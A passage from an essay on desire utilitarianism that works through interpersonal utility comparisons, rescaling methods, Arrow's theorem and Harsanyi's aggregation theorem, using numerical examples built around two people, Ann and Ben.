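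In the debate, RyanCarey asked why the theory needed its own name. Ordinary utilitarians already recommend shaping desires when it works, and if the theory counts no other way of doing good, that restriction needs a defence. Fyfe's emphasis on praise and blame is a useful reminder that policies teach people what to want. But he still needs the measurements an ordinary utilitarian needs, because the figures of 3 and 20 in the case of the sect are meaningless unless one person's desire can be stronger than another's.

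## Comparing one person's desires with another's

Comparing the sect members' desire to worship, with a strength of 20, to their neighbours' desire to stop them, with a strength of 3, assumes that a unit of desire is the same amount in everybody. People's preferences alone don't guarantee this, because the unit of a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale is arbitrary. The scale can show that a woman wants a book 60% as much as a concert ticket, but not whether she wants the book more than her neighbour does.

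Suppose Ann and Ben have to settle on one of three options, X, Y and Z. The first two rows give their ratings, and the rest give the totals:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Total if we triple Ben's ratings | 1 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Total if we triple Ann's ratings | 3 | 2.3 | 1 |

Y wins on the original ratings with 1.1, against 1 each for X and Z. If we triple Ben's ratings, Z wins, and if we triple Ann's, X wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

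The planner needs to know how many of Ann's units one of Ben's is worth. If we call that number *k*, the totals are 1 for X, 0.6 + 0.5*k* for Y, and *k* for Z. X has the highest total if *k* is below 0.8, Z if it is above 1.2, and Y in between. The zero on each scale doesn't matter, since adding 10 to all of Ben's ratings would raise every total by the same amount.

The economist Stanley Jevons saw the problem in 1871, long before anyone measured preferences with gambles. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another, but that if it were more susceptible in every direction by the same ratio, nobody could ever discover the difference (quoted in Vlaovic 2006, *Utility Comparisons Naturalized*).

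### Robbins's objection

Robbins (1932), in *The Significance of Economic Science*, used this problem to attack a common argument for redistribution. People value an extra pound less as their income rises. From this, economists had concluded that an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one, so moving income from rich to poor would raise total utility if it didn't reduce production much. Robbins accepted the first claim, which compares one person's valuations at different incomes. He thought the conclusion had no scientific basis because it compares different people's valuations.

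He explained the difference by asking how economists could settle a disagreement. If they disagree about whether a man prefers one good to another at certain prices, they can ask him or watch what he buys. But asking won't settle how the satisfaction he gets from £1,000 compares with what another man gets from £2,000, since each might claim to get more. Testing the two men's blood wouldn't help either, because it would measure the state of their blood and not their satisfaction.

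Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation who insisted that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an inferior caste. Robbins thought we couldn't show this was false, even if we found it hateful. He thought the assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction was just as unprovable. He was happy to adopt that assumption as a convenient convention, and believed modern societies built on any other would be unstable, but he objected to economists presenting it as science. He added that even a scientific proof that a policy increased total satisfaction wouldn't show that society ought to adopt it.

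Robbins was right that neither Ann's and Ben's choices nor their reports could settle the value of *k*. But *k* could still have a value, because Ben might really want Z more than Ann wants X even if neither of them could prove it. Robbins also moved quickly from the claim that nobody can test a comparison to the claim that it is "essentially normative". Someone who says that Ben is in more pain than Ann may be guessing, but the guess is about their pain, not about how anyone should treat them.

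### Arrow's theorem

If economists can't compare people's satisfactions, they might still try to judge policies by how each person ranks the options. Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no method of doing this is fully satisfactory. He agreed with Robbins about comparisons, holding that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*).

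Arrow considered rules that take everyone's rankings of three or more options and produce a ranking for society. If society ranks X above Y and Y above Z, it must also rank X above Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists four more conditions. The rule must work for any combination of coherent individual rankings. If everybody prefers X to Y, society must rank X above Y. There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences society always follows. Finally, society's ranking of any two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow's theorem is that no rule satisfies all these conditions.

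Majority voting fails because majority preferences can form a cycle, as the French mathematician Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose one voter ranks the options X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) presents the theorem as a general form of this result. Any rule that meets the other conditions will give an inconsistent social ranking for some set of voters.

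The independence condition can exclude information that matters. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, repeat an example from the economist David Pearce, in which somebody must choose between two outcomes for five kindergarten children. Four prefer the first outcome, in which they each get 1,001 toys, to the second, in which they each get 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness, and only the second outcome includes a cure. If we know only how each child ranks the two outcomes, the first has four supporters and the second has one. To see why the second is better, we need to know how much each child has at stake, which a ranking of two options can't show.

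### Which comparisons a sum needs

Amartya Sen argued that someone who is judging welfare, and not just counting votes, may need more information than rankings provide. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) credits him with showing that Arrow's result no longer holds once we admit some comparisons between people. From 1970 onwards, Sen and others worked out which comparisons make which rules possible:

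| What the planner can compare | Example | Can the planner add? |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's rankings | Ann prefers X to Y | No |
| The sizes of one person's gains | Ann gains more from Z to Y than from Y to X | No |
| Different people's levels | Ann is worse off than Ben | No |
| Different people's gains | Ann gains more than Ben loses | Yes |

The second row may be surprising, because it includes everything on a von Neumann-Morgenstern scale. But knowing the sizes of each person's own gains doesn't solve Arrow's problem if we can multiply Ben's numbers without changing Ann's. With the information in the third row, a planner can help whoever is worst off, as John Rawls recommended for basic goods, but can't decide whether a small gain for that person is worth a large loss for somebody else.

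Comparing people's gains requires a common unit of utility but not a common zero. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, prove a version of an older theorem about a planner who compares gains but not levels. If the planner also treats everyone alike, prefers any change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and ranks any two options using only people's utilities from those two, then the planner must rank options by the sum of utilities.

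The unit doesn't have to be exact. Sen gave the example of Nero, who may have gained something from the burning of Rome. We can be confident that he gained less than the other Romans lost in total, even though we can't say how many of his units equal one of theirs. Similarly, if the planner knew only that *k* was between 0.9 and 1.1, Y would still be the best choice for Ann and Ben. Sen called this partial comparability. It makes the problem easier, but the planner still needs some reason to think that *k* is near 1 rather than near 3.

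### Imagining being somebody else

Harsanyi thought that people already make these comparisons by imagining themselves in each other's place. In his paper on substantive goods, he described each person's situation as their objective circumstances paired with their personal attitudes. To compare Ann with Ben, a judge asks whether it would be preferable to have Ann's circumstances and attitudes or Ben's. Philosophers call this kind of preference an extended preference.

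Extended preferences can give a value for *k* if the judge also has them about gambles. Suppose one gamble gives the judge an even chance of being Ann with X or Ben with X, and another gives an even chance of being Ann with Z or Ben with Y. If the judge turns out to be Ann, the second gamble is worse by the whole distance between her best and worst options. If the judge turns out to be Ben, it is better by half the distance between his. If the judge is indifferent between the gambles, half of Ben's scale must be worth as much as all of Ann's, so *k* is 2 and Z ranks highest.

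A second judge might think the whole of Ben's scale is worth the same as the whole of Ann's, so that *k* is 1 and Y wins. Harsanyi admitted that judges may disagree somewhat and that nobody can fully escape personal bias. He compared the judge to a historian with strong political views who tries to describe the past fairly, and he thought most judges would reach similar enough conclusions.

Harsanyi's reason was that the same psychological laws govern everybody. In an earlier essay he assumed that people's basic reactions to any situation will be much the same once we allow for differences in taste, education and so on. If so, two judges who knew enough about Ann and Ben ought to agree. Vlaovic doubts this assumption, and also doubts Harsanyi's claim that people ordinarily make comparisons by imagining themselves in someone else's place. He says he can't remember ever having done so.

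Another difficulty is that judges who know all the same facts may still prefer different lives. One may like Ben's intensity and the other Ann's calm. Harsanyi asks them to set aside their own attitudes as far as possible, but a judge who set all of them aside would have no basis for preferring either life. The judge could instead go by how satisfied Ann and Ben are, but would first have to compare their satisfaction, and the extended preference would only reflect the result.

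Daniel Hausman, in "The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons" (1995), held that a theorist who equates welfare with preference satisfaction should compare how well Ann's and Ben's own preferences are satisfied, not which of the two somebody else would rather be. Hilary Greaves and Harvey Lederman are more sympathetic to extended preferences, arguing in "Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being" (2018) that it makes sense to have preferences about being someone with different tastes. But they conclude that a theory of welfare based on such preferences will conflict with the ordinary preference theory, yield too few comparisons, or have other odd consequences.

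The two judges' disagreement shows why a theorist might end up with too few comparisons. If we accept only the comparisons on which all judges agree, we can say that Y is better than X for Ann and Ben, since this is true whether *k* is 1 or 2, but we can't say whether Y is better than Z. We could instead combine the judges' extended preferences into a single ranking, but in an earlier paper Greaves and Lederman showed this leads to a problem like Arrow's. They recommend rules for combining the judges' preferences that give up the independence condition. Their advice is reasonable, but it means extended preferences don't settle the comparison until someone chooses a rule.

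Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, replaces the imaginary judges with the concern people actually have for each other. When someone gives to one charity rather than another, or supports a policy that helps some people and hurts others, they implicitly weigh those people's interests. Mori leaves people's preferences about others out of the social total but uses them to decide how much each person's own preferences should count. The weight of one person relative to another is the geometric mean of the relative weights everyone gives the two.

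Suppose that X, Y and Z differ only in what Ann and Ben each get. Ann gives her own ratings four times the weight of Ben's, and Ben gives his own ratings nine times the weight of Ann's. The weight of Ann relative to Ben is then:

**√(4 × 1/9) = 2/3**

One of Ben's units is therefore worth 1.5 of Ann's, and Z wins. Tripling Ben's ratings would make no difference, because Ann and Ben would each give the new numbers a third of the weight they gave the old ones. So Mori's method provides a unit that doesn't depend on how we write down the scales.

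But Ben counts for more than Ann only because he is more selfish. In a large society this hardly matters, since each person's opinion has little effect on the mean. If one person in a society of a thousand multiplied the weight they gave themselves by a million, their weight in the total would rise by about 1.4%. Widespread prejudice, however, matters a great deal. Suppose half the population belongs to the caste Robbins imagined and gives its own members ten times the weight of outsiders, while the other half gives everyone equal weight. Each member of the caste would then count for √10, or about 3.2, times as much as an outsider. Mori's method also requires everyone to care at least a little about everybody else and to accept other people's tastes, which Mori acknowledges is a strong assumption.

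### Giving everyone the same range

A simpler method, which economists call relative utilitarianism, is to give each person's worst option a 0 and their best option a 1, and then add up the ratings. Nobody has to imagine being Ann or Ben. Their original ratings already have this form, and Y has the highest total. Neither of them can gain influence by using bigger numbers.

Now add a fourth option, W, which Ann rates at 0 and Ben rates at −3 on his old scale. Ben's ratings now run from −3 to 1, so we have to add 3 to each and divide by 4:

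| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, old scale | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −3 |
| Ben, rescaled | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1 | 0 |
| Total after rescaling | 1.75 | 1.475 | 1 | 0 |

X now beats Y by 1.75 to 1.475. W comes last and nobody would choose it, but adding it to the list changed the winner from Y to X.

Peitler and Schlag think some options outside the immediate choice should affect it. If we rescale the kindergarten children's preferences using only the two outcomes, every child gives one outcome 1 and the other 0, so the extra toys get a total of 4 and the cure gets 1. Peitler and Schlag therefore add possible outcomes in which one of the other four children dies. Compared with dying, having 1,000 toys is almost as good as having 1,001, so each of the four might rate having 1,000 at 0.999. The cure then gets a total of about 5, and the extra toys get 4.

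They prove that one set of axioms leads to rescaling by the options on the menu, and another leads to rescaling by every option that could be on it. In both cases, adding an option makes no difference if, for each person, some gamble among the other options is exactly as good. W doesn't meet this condition because every gamble among X, Y and Z is better for Ben than W.

The kindergarten example is persuasive because we already believe that death would be about equally bad for each child. We have no similar belief about how bad W would be for Ben. His rating of −3 may show that he has little at stake between X and Z, in which case we were right to shrink those differences. It may instead show that he feels more strongly about W than Ann feels about anything, in which case the correct *k* is 1 and Y is still the best choice. Rescaling assumes the first explanation, but Ben's preferences are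 consistent with both.

Rescaling can also discard information we do have. *Rational Bargaining* (2026), which derives a relative utilitarian rule for bargaining, gives the example of two people who want the same item. One would pay $100 for it and the other $50. It seems reasonable to give it to the person who would pay $100, but a rule that ignores the scale of their valuations has to treat this case like one in which both would pay $50. If money is a good enough common unit, which is a question for welfare economics, we should not rescale the bids.

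Hausman thought that rescaling everyone from 0 to 1 was the only defensible way to compare people if welfare is the satisfaction of preferences. He found the results so implausible that he rejected this view of welfare. For example, a labourer who has learned to want only regular meals, and gets them, may be close to 1 on her own scale, while a millionaire who longs to rule the world may be far below 1 on his. It would be absurd to conclude that the labourer is better off. This is a strong argument against using the method to compare how well off people are, but a weaker one against using it to compare their gains, which is all the utilitarian sum requires.

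Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord defended a different rescaling in "Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons" (2020). They would give everyone's ratings the same variance by dividing each person's ratings by their standard deviation. The variance is the average squared distance of a person's ratings from that person's mean rating, and the standard deviation is its square root.

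Equalising variance aims to give people an equal say overall, with the advantage of taking account of all of a person's ratings, not just the highest and lowest. Suppose there are ten options. One person wants a single option and is indifferent between the other nine, while another likes five and dislikes five. If both scales run from 0 to 1, the first person has no influence over most choices between two options. The standard deviations are 0.3 and 0.5, so setting both to 1 stretches the first person's scale to a length of 3.3 and the second person's to only 2.

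For Ann and Ben, the two methods give similar results at first. Their standard deviations are 0.411 and 0.408, so Y scores highest with about 2.68, followed by Z with 2.45 and X with 2.43. Adding W raises Ben's standard deviation to 1.56 but leaves Ann's at about 0.42, and X then scores higher than Y, with 2.36 against 1.74. Equalising variance therefore doesn't solve the problem caused by adding W.

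Using the standard deviation also creates a new problem. If we remove W again and add four options that Ann rates at 0.5 and Ben rates at 0, Ann's standard deviation falls more than Ben's, and X now beats Y by 3.71 to 3.60. A scale from 0 to 1 wouldn't be affected, because the new ratings are within both people's old ranges. The four options could be the same building in four colours. We could count them as one, but we would then need a rule for how different two options must be to count separately.

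Giving everyone an equal say is a sensible aim for a voting system, but it doesn't show that Ann and Ben have equally strong desires. A utilitarian who adopts this aim is no longer asking how much satisfaction each option would produce.

### Choosing a common unit

In Caradonna and Raines's theory, the common unit is a change that everyone regards as an improvement and that doesn't alter how anyone ranks two options if we apply the same amount of it to both. A person's utility scale is in this unit if one unit of the change always raises their utility by 1.

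Ann and Ben have such a unit. Both would rather have Y for certain than a gamble with a 55% chance of X and a 45% chance of Z. The gamble is worth 0.55 to Ann and 0.45 to Ben, so each gains 0.05 by getting Y instead. If we count this improvement as one unit for each of them, *k* is 1 and Y ranks highest.

We could equally well have started from a gamble with a 52% chance of X and a 48% chance of Z. Getting Y instead is worth 0.08 to Ann and 0.02 to Ben. If we count each person's gain as one unit, one of Ben's old units is worth four of Ann's, and Z is the best option. If we start from 58% and 42%, the gains are 0.02 and 0.08, so one of Ann's old units is worth four of Ben's, and X is the best option. Each unit meets the conditions, so the planner can't use the theory to choose among them.

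Caradonna and Raines accept this. They claim only that a planner who uses a common unit is being consistent, not that the comparisons match anyone's actual feelings. They show that relative utilitarianism is one choice of unit among several for people with preferences about gambles, so there is no special reason to treat it as the neutral way to add utilities. There may also be no common unit. For example, if Ann rated Y at 0.5 rather than 0.6, her preferences would be exactly opposed to Ben's, and no change could please them both.

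This partly answers a complaint of Arrow's that they quote: "I have no objection to adding them up if there's something to add." They have shown what could be added. But the planner needs a reason to believe that the chosen improvement matters as much to Ben as to Ann, and Ann and Ben's shared preference for it doesn't provide one.

### Avoiding the comparison

The psychologist Louis Narens and the philosopher Brian Skyrms suggested in *The Pursuit of Happiness* (2020) that utilitarians could multiply people's utilities instead of adding them. Browning and Veit (2021), in *Does utilitarianism need a rethink?*, explain that the unit used for each person's utility then doesn't affect the ranking of the options. For Ann and Ben, X and Z each have a product of 0, while Y has 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If we triple Ben's ratings, Y's product rises to 0.9 and the others stay at 0, so Y still wins. *Invariant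 Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) reports that in game theory, too, rescaling one player's utility changes a measure of efficiency based on the sum, but not one based on the product.

Multiplying requires a meaningful zero instead. If we add 1 to all of Ann's ratings, the products become 0 for X, 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 for Y and 1 × 1 = 1 for Z, so Z wins. Narens and Skyrms, who were measuring pleasure and pain, put the zero at the point where an experience is worth no more than having no experience. Even with a zero, their method can't combine pleasures with pains or compare groups with different members.

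The method also doesn't completely avoid weighing one person's gain against another's, although it seems to. Multiplying utilities ranks outcomes in the same order as adding their logarithms, so a 10% gain in Ann's utility counts as much as a 10% gain in Ben's, which may be a fair rule.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, avoid comparing strengths of preference by using a median. When prices change, they work out the most money each consumer could give up without being worse off than before, and judge the change by the middle figure. This prevents a few people with extreme valuations from deciding the result. But it also means that in the kindergarten example, where the median child gains a toy, the method approves the change however much the fifth child loses.

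Narens and Skyrms also proposed to keep summing utilities and fix the units by agreement. People would discuss how their utilities should compare until they settled on a rate of exchange, much as they settle on other social conventions. Narens and Skyrms think there is no true rate to discover, so comparisons have "a moral status rather than a factual one". This is close to what Robbins said about assuming equal capacities. However, the agreement would depend on the parties' goodwill, and a powerful group might exploit a weaker one. For example, Robbins's caste could bargain for the tenfold advantage it claimed and get it.

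### Looking for the unit in the brain

Browning and Veit think it is too soon to give up on a factual answer. People have similar nervous systems and a common evolutionary history, and these similarities may ground facts about how intense one person's experiences are compared with another's. Their argument is about pleasure and pain, but Vlaovic had already made a similar proposal for desire. He starts from Timothy Schroeder's theory, which identifies desires with the brain's system of reward-based learning.

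According to this theory, two small structures in the brain release dopamine at a steady rate, and release more when a person unexpectedly gets something they want. A reward that the person fully expected produces no change. The change in dopamine therefore reflects the difference between the satisfaction a person gets and the satisfaction they expected. To measure how much a stamp collector wants the last stamp in a set, experimenters would have to convince him that he wouldn't get it, and then give it to him.

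Vlaovic saw that the amount of dopamine would be a poor measure of a desire's strength. A 150-kilogram football player may have a bigger brain than a small child, and may release more dopamine over a trivial wish than the child over a desperate one. So he proposes to measure how much the dopamine signal strengthens or weakens the connections between nerve cells, and to compare this with the weakest and strongest signals the same brain could produce.

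Vlaovic illustrates the idea with two measuring sticks, one a metre long and the other a metre and a half, each with ten evenly spaced marks. Suppose a woman wants a postgraduate degree, and her strongest possible signal changes her brain 1.5 times as much as the stamp collector's strongest possible signal changes his. If her desire for the degree and his desire for the stamp both reach the ninth mark on their own sticks, Vlaovic counts them as equally strong.

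This method again rescales everyone from 0 to 1, but uses the limits of each person's brain instead of their best and worst options. It has one advantage over the earlier version: adding W to the options doesn't change the limits of Ben's brain. But the experiment would show both that the two desires reach the same point on the scale and that the woman's changes her brain 1.5 times as much. We can't determine from the measurements which of these facts to use. If the woman is capable of stronger desires than the stamp collector, Vlaovic's method will remove that difference.

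The method also depends on Schroeder's theory of desire, and it isn't clear that the reward signal measures the kind of strength that matters for welfare. Nicotine acts on the dopamine system, so each cigarette might produce a strong signal in Jack, the smoker, even though he would much rather quit. Vlaovic acknowledges that scientists understand much less about aversion, which the total has to include.

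Even so, biology gives a better answer to the man from the superior caste than Robbins allowed. We can't observe other people's desires directly, but we infer that they have them because they resemble us in body and behaviour. If members of two castes have the same kind of brain, learn at the same rate and go to similar lengths for food when hungry, a tenfold difference in the strength of their desires would be very hard to explain. Such evidence can make extreme values of *k* implausible, which may be enough for a planner to choose when one option is much better for many people. But to choose between X and Y for Ann and Ben, the planner has to know whether *k* is above or below 0.8, and general similarities between people are too imprecise to show that.

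## From many scales to one sum: Harsanyi's theorems

Even if a planner knew how many of Ann's units one of Ben's is worth, they would still need a reason to add the two scales, since multiplying them or favouring whoever is worst off would also produce a ranking. Most utilitarians have taken adding for granted. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, say this even of Mill, Sidgwick and Hare. Harsanyi argued for adding, and his two main arguments both start from choices between gambles.

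### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi published the first argument in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953). He imagined an observer who must choose between social arrangements, knowing that they have an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place. Harsanyi later traced this idea of impartiality to Adam Smith, for whom judging morally meant seeing a situation as a sympathetic onlooker with no stake in it would. If the observer's preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the observer will choose the arrangement with the highest expected utility. Because the chances are equal, an arrangement's expected utility is the average utility of all the places in it. If the number of people is fixed, the arrangement with the highest average also has the highest sum.

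The argument also needs the assumption that when the observer imagines being Ann, they take on her tastes and rank the options as she does. The observer's scale for being Ann is then Ann's own scale, except that its zero and unit may differ. Harsanyi first mentioned this assumption in a footnote to *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955).

Ann rated X, Y and Z at 1, 0.6 and 0, and Ben rated them at 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose the observer would value their lives as follows:

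| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Ann | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Being Ben | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Both rows keep the proportions of the original ratings. For example, Y is 60% of the way from Ann's worst option to her best. Z has the highest average because Ben's scale spans 0.8 units on the observer's scale and Ann's spans 0.5, which makes one of Ben's units worth 1.6 of hers. The argument explains why we should add, but the rate of exchange between their units comes from the observer's extended preferences.

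In *On the Refutation of Utilitarianism*, another essay in the Miller and Williams collection, David Gauthier objects that the observer will not maximise the average satisfaction of the people involved. A rational observer maximises the average of their own utilities for being each person, which may differ from that average satisfaction. In Mill's comparison between Socrates dissatisfied and a fool satisfied, the fool's preferences are better satisfied, but the observer may still prefer to be Socrates.

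This matters less than Gauthier suggests if the same people will exist, with the same characters, whatever the planner does. An observer who would simply rather be Socrates adds a constant to every number in Socrates' row. If the constant is 0.3 and there are two people, every option's average rises by 0.15 and the ranking stays the same. The observer's taste affects the result only if it also stretches Socrates' scale, so that Socrates' gains count for more, or if the options change what people are like. In Gauthier's example of the second kind, one prospect offers a better chance of being a philosopher and another a better chance of being a baseball player. Average utility is the same in both, but observers who prefer different lives will choose differently.

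We could also ask the observer to forget their own tastes. Gauthier replies that nobody would then be left to have a preference. The observer could still calculate the average of everyone else's preferences, but the result would not be the observer's own preference. This is a serious problem for the claim that a rational individual would choose the sum. Harsanyi's second argument has the advantage of not needing an observer.

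### The aggregation theorem

The second argument, from the 1955 paper, rests on three assumptions about a set of lotteries, which are gambles over possible outcomes for everyone. First, each person's preferences over these lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Second, a social ranking of the same lotteries, which we can think of as the planner's moral preferences, also satisfies the axioms. Third, if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the social ranking places them equally, a condition called Pareto indifference.

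Take any von Neumann-Morgenstern scales v₁ to vₙ for the individuals and V for society. The theorem is that there are numbers a₁ to aₙ and b such that, for every lottery:

**V = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ + b**

Society's utility is therefore a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. This is surprising because none of the assumptions involves addition. Harsanyi also gets a complete social ranking, which Arrow found impossible, because Harsanyi uses people's preferences about gambles and doesn't impose Arrow's independence condition.

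Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people, and we can follow their method with numbers. Ann and Ben can each get a holiday, a concert ticket, or nothing. Both like the holiday best. On each person's own scale, the holiday has utility 1 and getting nothing has utility 0. Ann rates the ticket at 0.6 and Ben rates it at 0.5. On the social scale, the utility is 1 if both get a holiday and 0 if both get nothing. We want to find *x*, the social utility of giving each of them a ticket.

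First, compare two lotteries. In one, a coin toss decides whether both get tickets or neither does. In the other, it decides which of them gets the only ticket. Each person has a 50% chance of a ticket either way, so both are indifferent, and society must be too. If *A* is the social utility of giving a ticket only to Ann, and *B* that of giving one only to Ben, then:

**½x + ½(0) = ½A + ½B, so x = A + B**

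Next, Ann is indifferent between a ticket and a 60% chance of a holiday. If Ben gets nothing in either case, he is indifferent as well. So *A* must be 0.6 times the social utility of giving a holiday only to Ann, which we can call *w*. By the same reasoning, *B* is 0.5 times *v*, the social utility of giving a holiday only to Ben. Therefore:

**x = 0.6w + 0.5v**

This is a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. Repeating the first step with holidays instead of tickets gives *w* + *v* = 1. If both weights are 0.5, then *x* is 0.55, and if *w* is 0.4 and *v* is 0.6, then *x* is 0.54.

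In the proof, utilities add because the axioms make us average them over the possible results of a coin toss, and Pareto indifference lets us exchange a lottery in which two people benefit together for one in which they benefit separately. The proof assumes that we can combine any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Ben. Harsanyi relied on this assumption but did not state it until 1992. The theorem is true without it, but the weights may not be unique.

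### The weights

The theorem does not determine *w* and *v*. A planner who valued Ann's utility a thousand times as much as Ben's would satisfy all three assumptions. Harsanyi thought that such a planner was at least acting as if they had compared the two people, much as someone who bets consistently acts as if they had assigned probabilities. The forum post *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes him as saying that equal weights need no additional ethical postulate, but he bases this on the observer's equal chance of being anyone, not on the aggregation theorem.

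The weights needn't even be positive. Suppose society's utility is −v₁ − v₂, so that a lottery is better the worse it is for Ann and Ben. If both are indifferent between two lotteries, society is too, so this ranking meets Harsanyi's condition. Strong Pareto excludes it by adding that if somebody prefers one lottery and nobody prefers the other, society must prefer the first. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) states that with strong Pareto, there is a set of weights that are all positive.

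Other sets of weights may fit the same ranking. The weights are unique only if nobody's scale is a weighted sum of other people's scales plus a constant. Suppose that Cara's rating of every lottery is the sum of Ann's and Ben's, so that v₃ = v₁ + v₂. If society's utility is v₁ + v₂ + v₃, we can also write it as 2v₁ + 2v₂ or as 3v₁ + 3v₂ − v₃. Cara's weight is 1, 0 or −1 depending on the formula, but the ranking is the same, so we can't infer from it how much Cara counts.

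The computer scientist Silviu Pitis uses the weaker condition in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) so that negative weights remain possible. Pitis thinks that if everyone but a sociopath is indifferent between two options, society may reasonably prefer the one the sociopath dislikes. Harsanyi would have excluded the malicious preference before adding up utilities, but a negative weight counts against everything the sociopath wants, including relief from pain.

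To get equal weights, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who is at which level of welfare. Choose scales for Ann and Ben with the weights already built in. If it doesn't matter which of them is at level *p* and which is at level *q*, then:

**u_Ann(p) + u_Ben(q) = u_Ann(q) + u_Ben(p)**

Rearranging this shows that Ben's scale and Ann's differ only by a constant. Without Harsanyi's assumptions, a planner who could compare only levels of welfare couldn't add Ben's welfare to Ann's.

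But if everyone has the same scale, everyone must have the same attitude to risk. If Ann would accept an even chance of a high or a low level rather than a middle one, Ben must accept it too. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk admit that this is incredible as a description of people. They follow the philosopher John Broome in applying the theorem to what is good for people rather than to what they prefer, so they can say that one attitude to risk is correct and some people have the wrong one. A desire utilitarian who thinks that Ann's good depends on what she wants can't give this answer.

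### Whether the numbers measure welfare

Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but denied that Harsanyi had proved utilitarianism. Utilitarianism adds up welfare, and Harsanyi had not shown that scales built from choices between gambles measure welfare. Sen objected that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities" for social welfare to be the sum of, and called the result primarily a representation theorem. John Weymark developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (1991).

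Weymark argues in part that even the addition depends on how we choose to write the numbers. Suppose society's value for each lottery is the sum of Ann's and Ben's. If we replace every value *u* with eᵘ, a larger number still means a better lottery, so every ranking stays the same. But society's number is now the product of Ann's and Ben's. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method makes the original numbers more convenient, but that doesn't show that they measure welfare.

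Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show why this matters. Suppose that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare, and compare two outcomes. In the first, two people have 5 units of welfare each. In the second, one has 10 and the other has none. Total welfare is 10 in both, so a utilitarian should be indifferent. But total utility is √5 + √5, or about 4.47, in the first outcome and √10 + 0, or about 3.16, in the second, so someone who follows Harsanyi's theorem will prefer the first. Ranking outcomes this way is a form of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off.

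A utilitarian therefore needs utility to rise in proportion to welfare. That would follow from what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it gives them more expected welfare. Broome says the hypothesis seems implausible at first, because it means that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing all of it is as good for you as keeping what you have. Many people would prefer to keep what they have, and they don't seem mistaken.

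Broome replies that amounts of welfare may have no meaning until we give them one. Hilary Greaves compares this to saying that one box is twice the size of another, which could mean twice the side length, surface area or volume. If "twice as much welfare" is similarly unclear, we can use gambles to define it. When an apple for certain is as good for someone as an even chance of a banana or a coconut, we say that the apple is halfway between the two in welfare. Bernoulli's hypothesis is then true by definition, and Harsanyi's sum is a sum of welfare.

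There are other ways to define the amounts. We could ask how many years in one state of health are as good as one year in another, or ask people to rank improvements directly, for example by saying whether going from coconut to apple is a bigger gain than going from apple to banana. Each method has its own assumptions, and the methods may give different amounts. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark concedes that Broome and Mathias Risse noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had missed, but he still rejects their proposal. In *Welfare vs. Utility* (2022), Dietrich argues for a measure of welfare that differs from von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, and says that using it changes analyses of social welfare.

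Broome's reply also creates a problem for a desire utilitarian. Summing satisfied and frustrated desires requires desires to be real states with strengths. If they are, the amount of welfare already has a meaning, and people's attitudes to gambles may misrepresent it. A theorist who defines strength by gambles avoids Sen's objection but can no longer say that the scale measures something people have independently of the scale.

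Fleurbaey and Mongin answer Sen without redefining welfare. They begin with a classical utilitarian who already has independent measures of everyone's welfare and ranks riskless outcomes by the sum of these measures. They suppose that the utilitarian can extend this ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. Given some technical assumptions, they prove that the independent measures must be von Neumann-Morgenstern scales.

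Suppose, as before, that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. A classical utilitarian is indifferent between giving two people 5 units of welfare each, giving 10 to the first person, and giving 10 to the second. By Harsanyi's theorem, a weighted sum of the square roots must give the same ranking. The last two outcomes are equal only if the two people have equal weights. But with equal weights, the sum is higher when each person has 5 units, which contradicts the utilitarian's indifference. To avoid the contradiction, utility must rise in a straight line with welfare.

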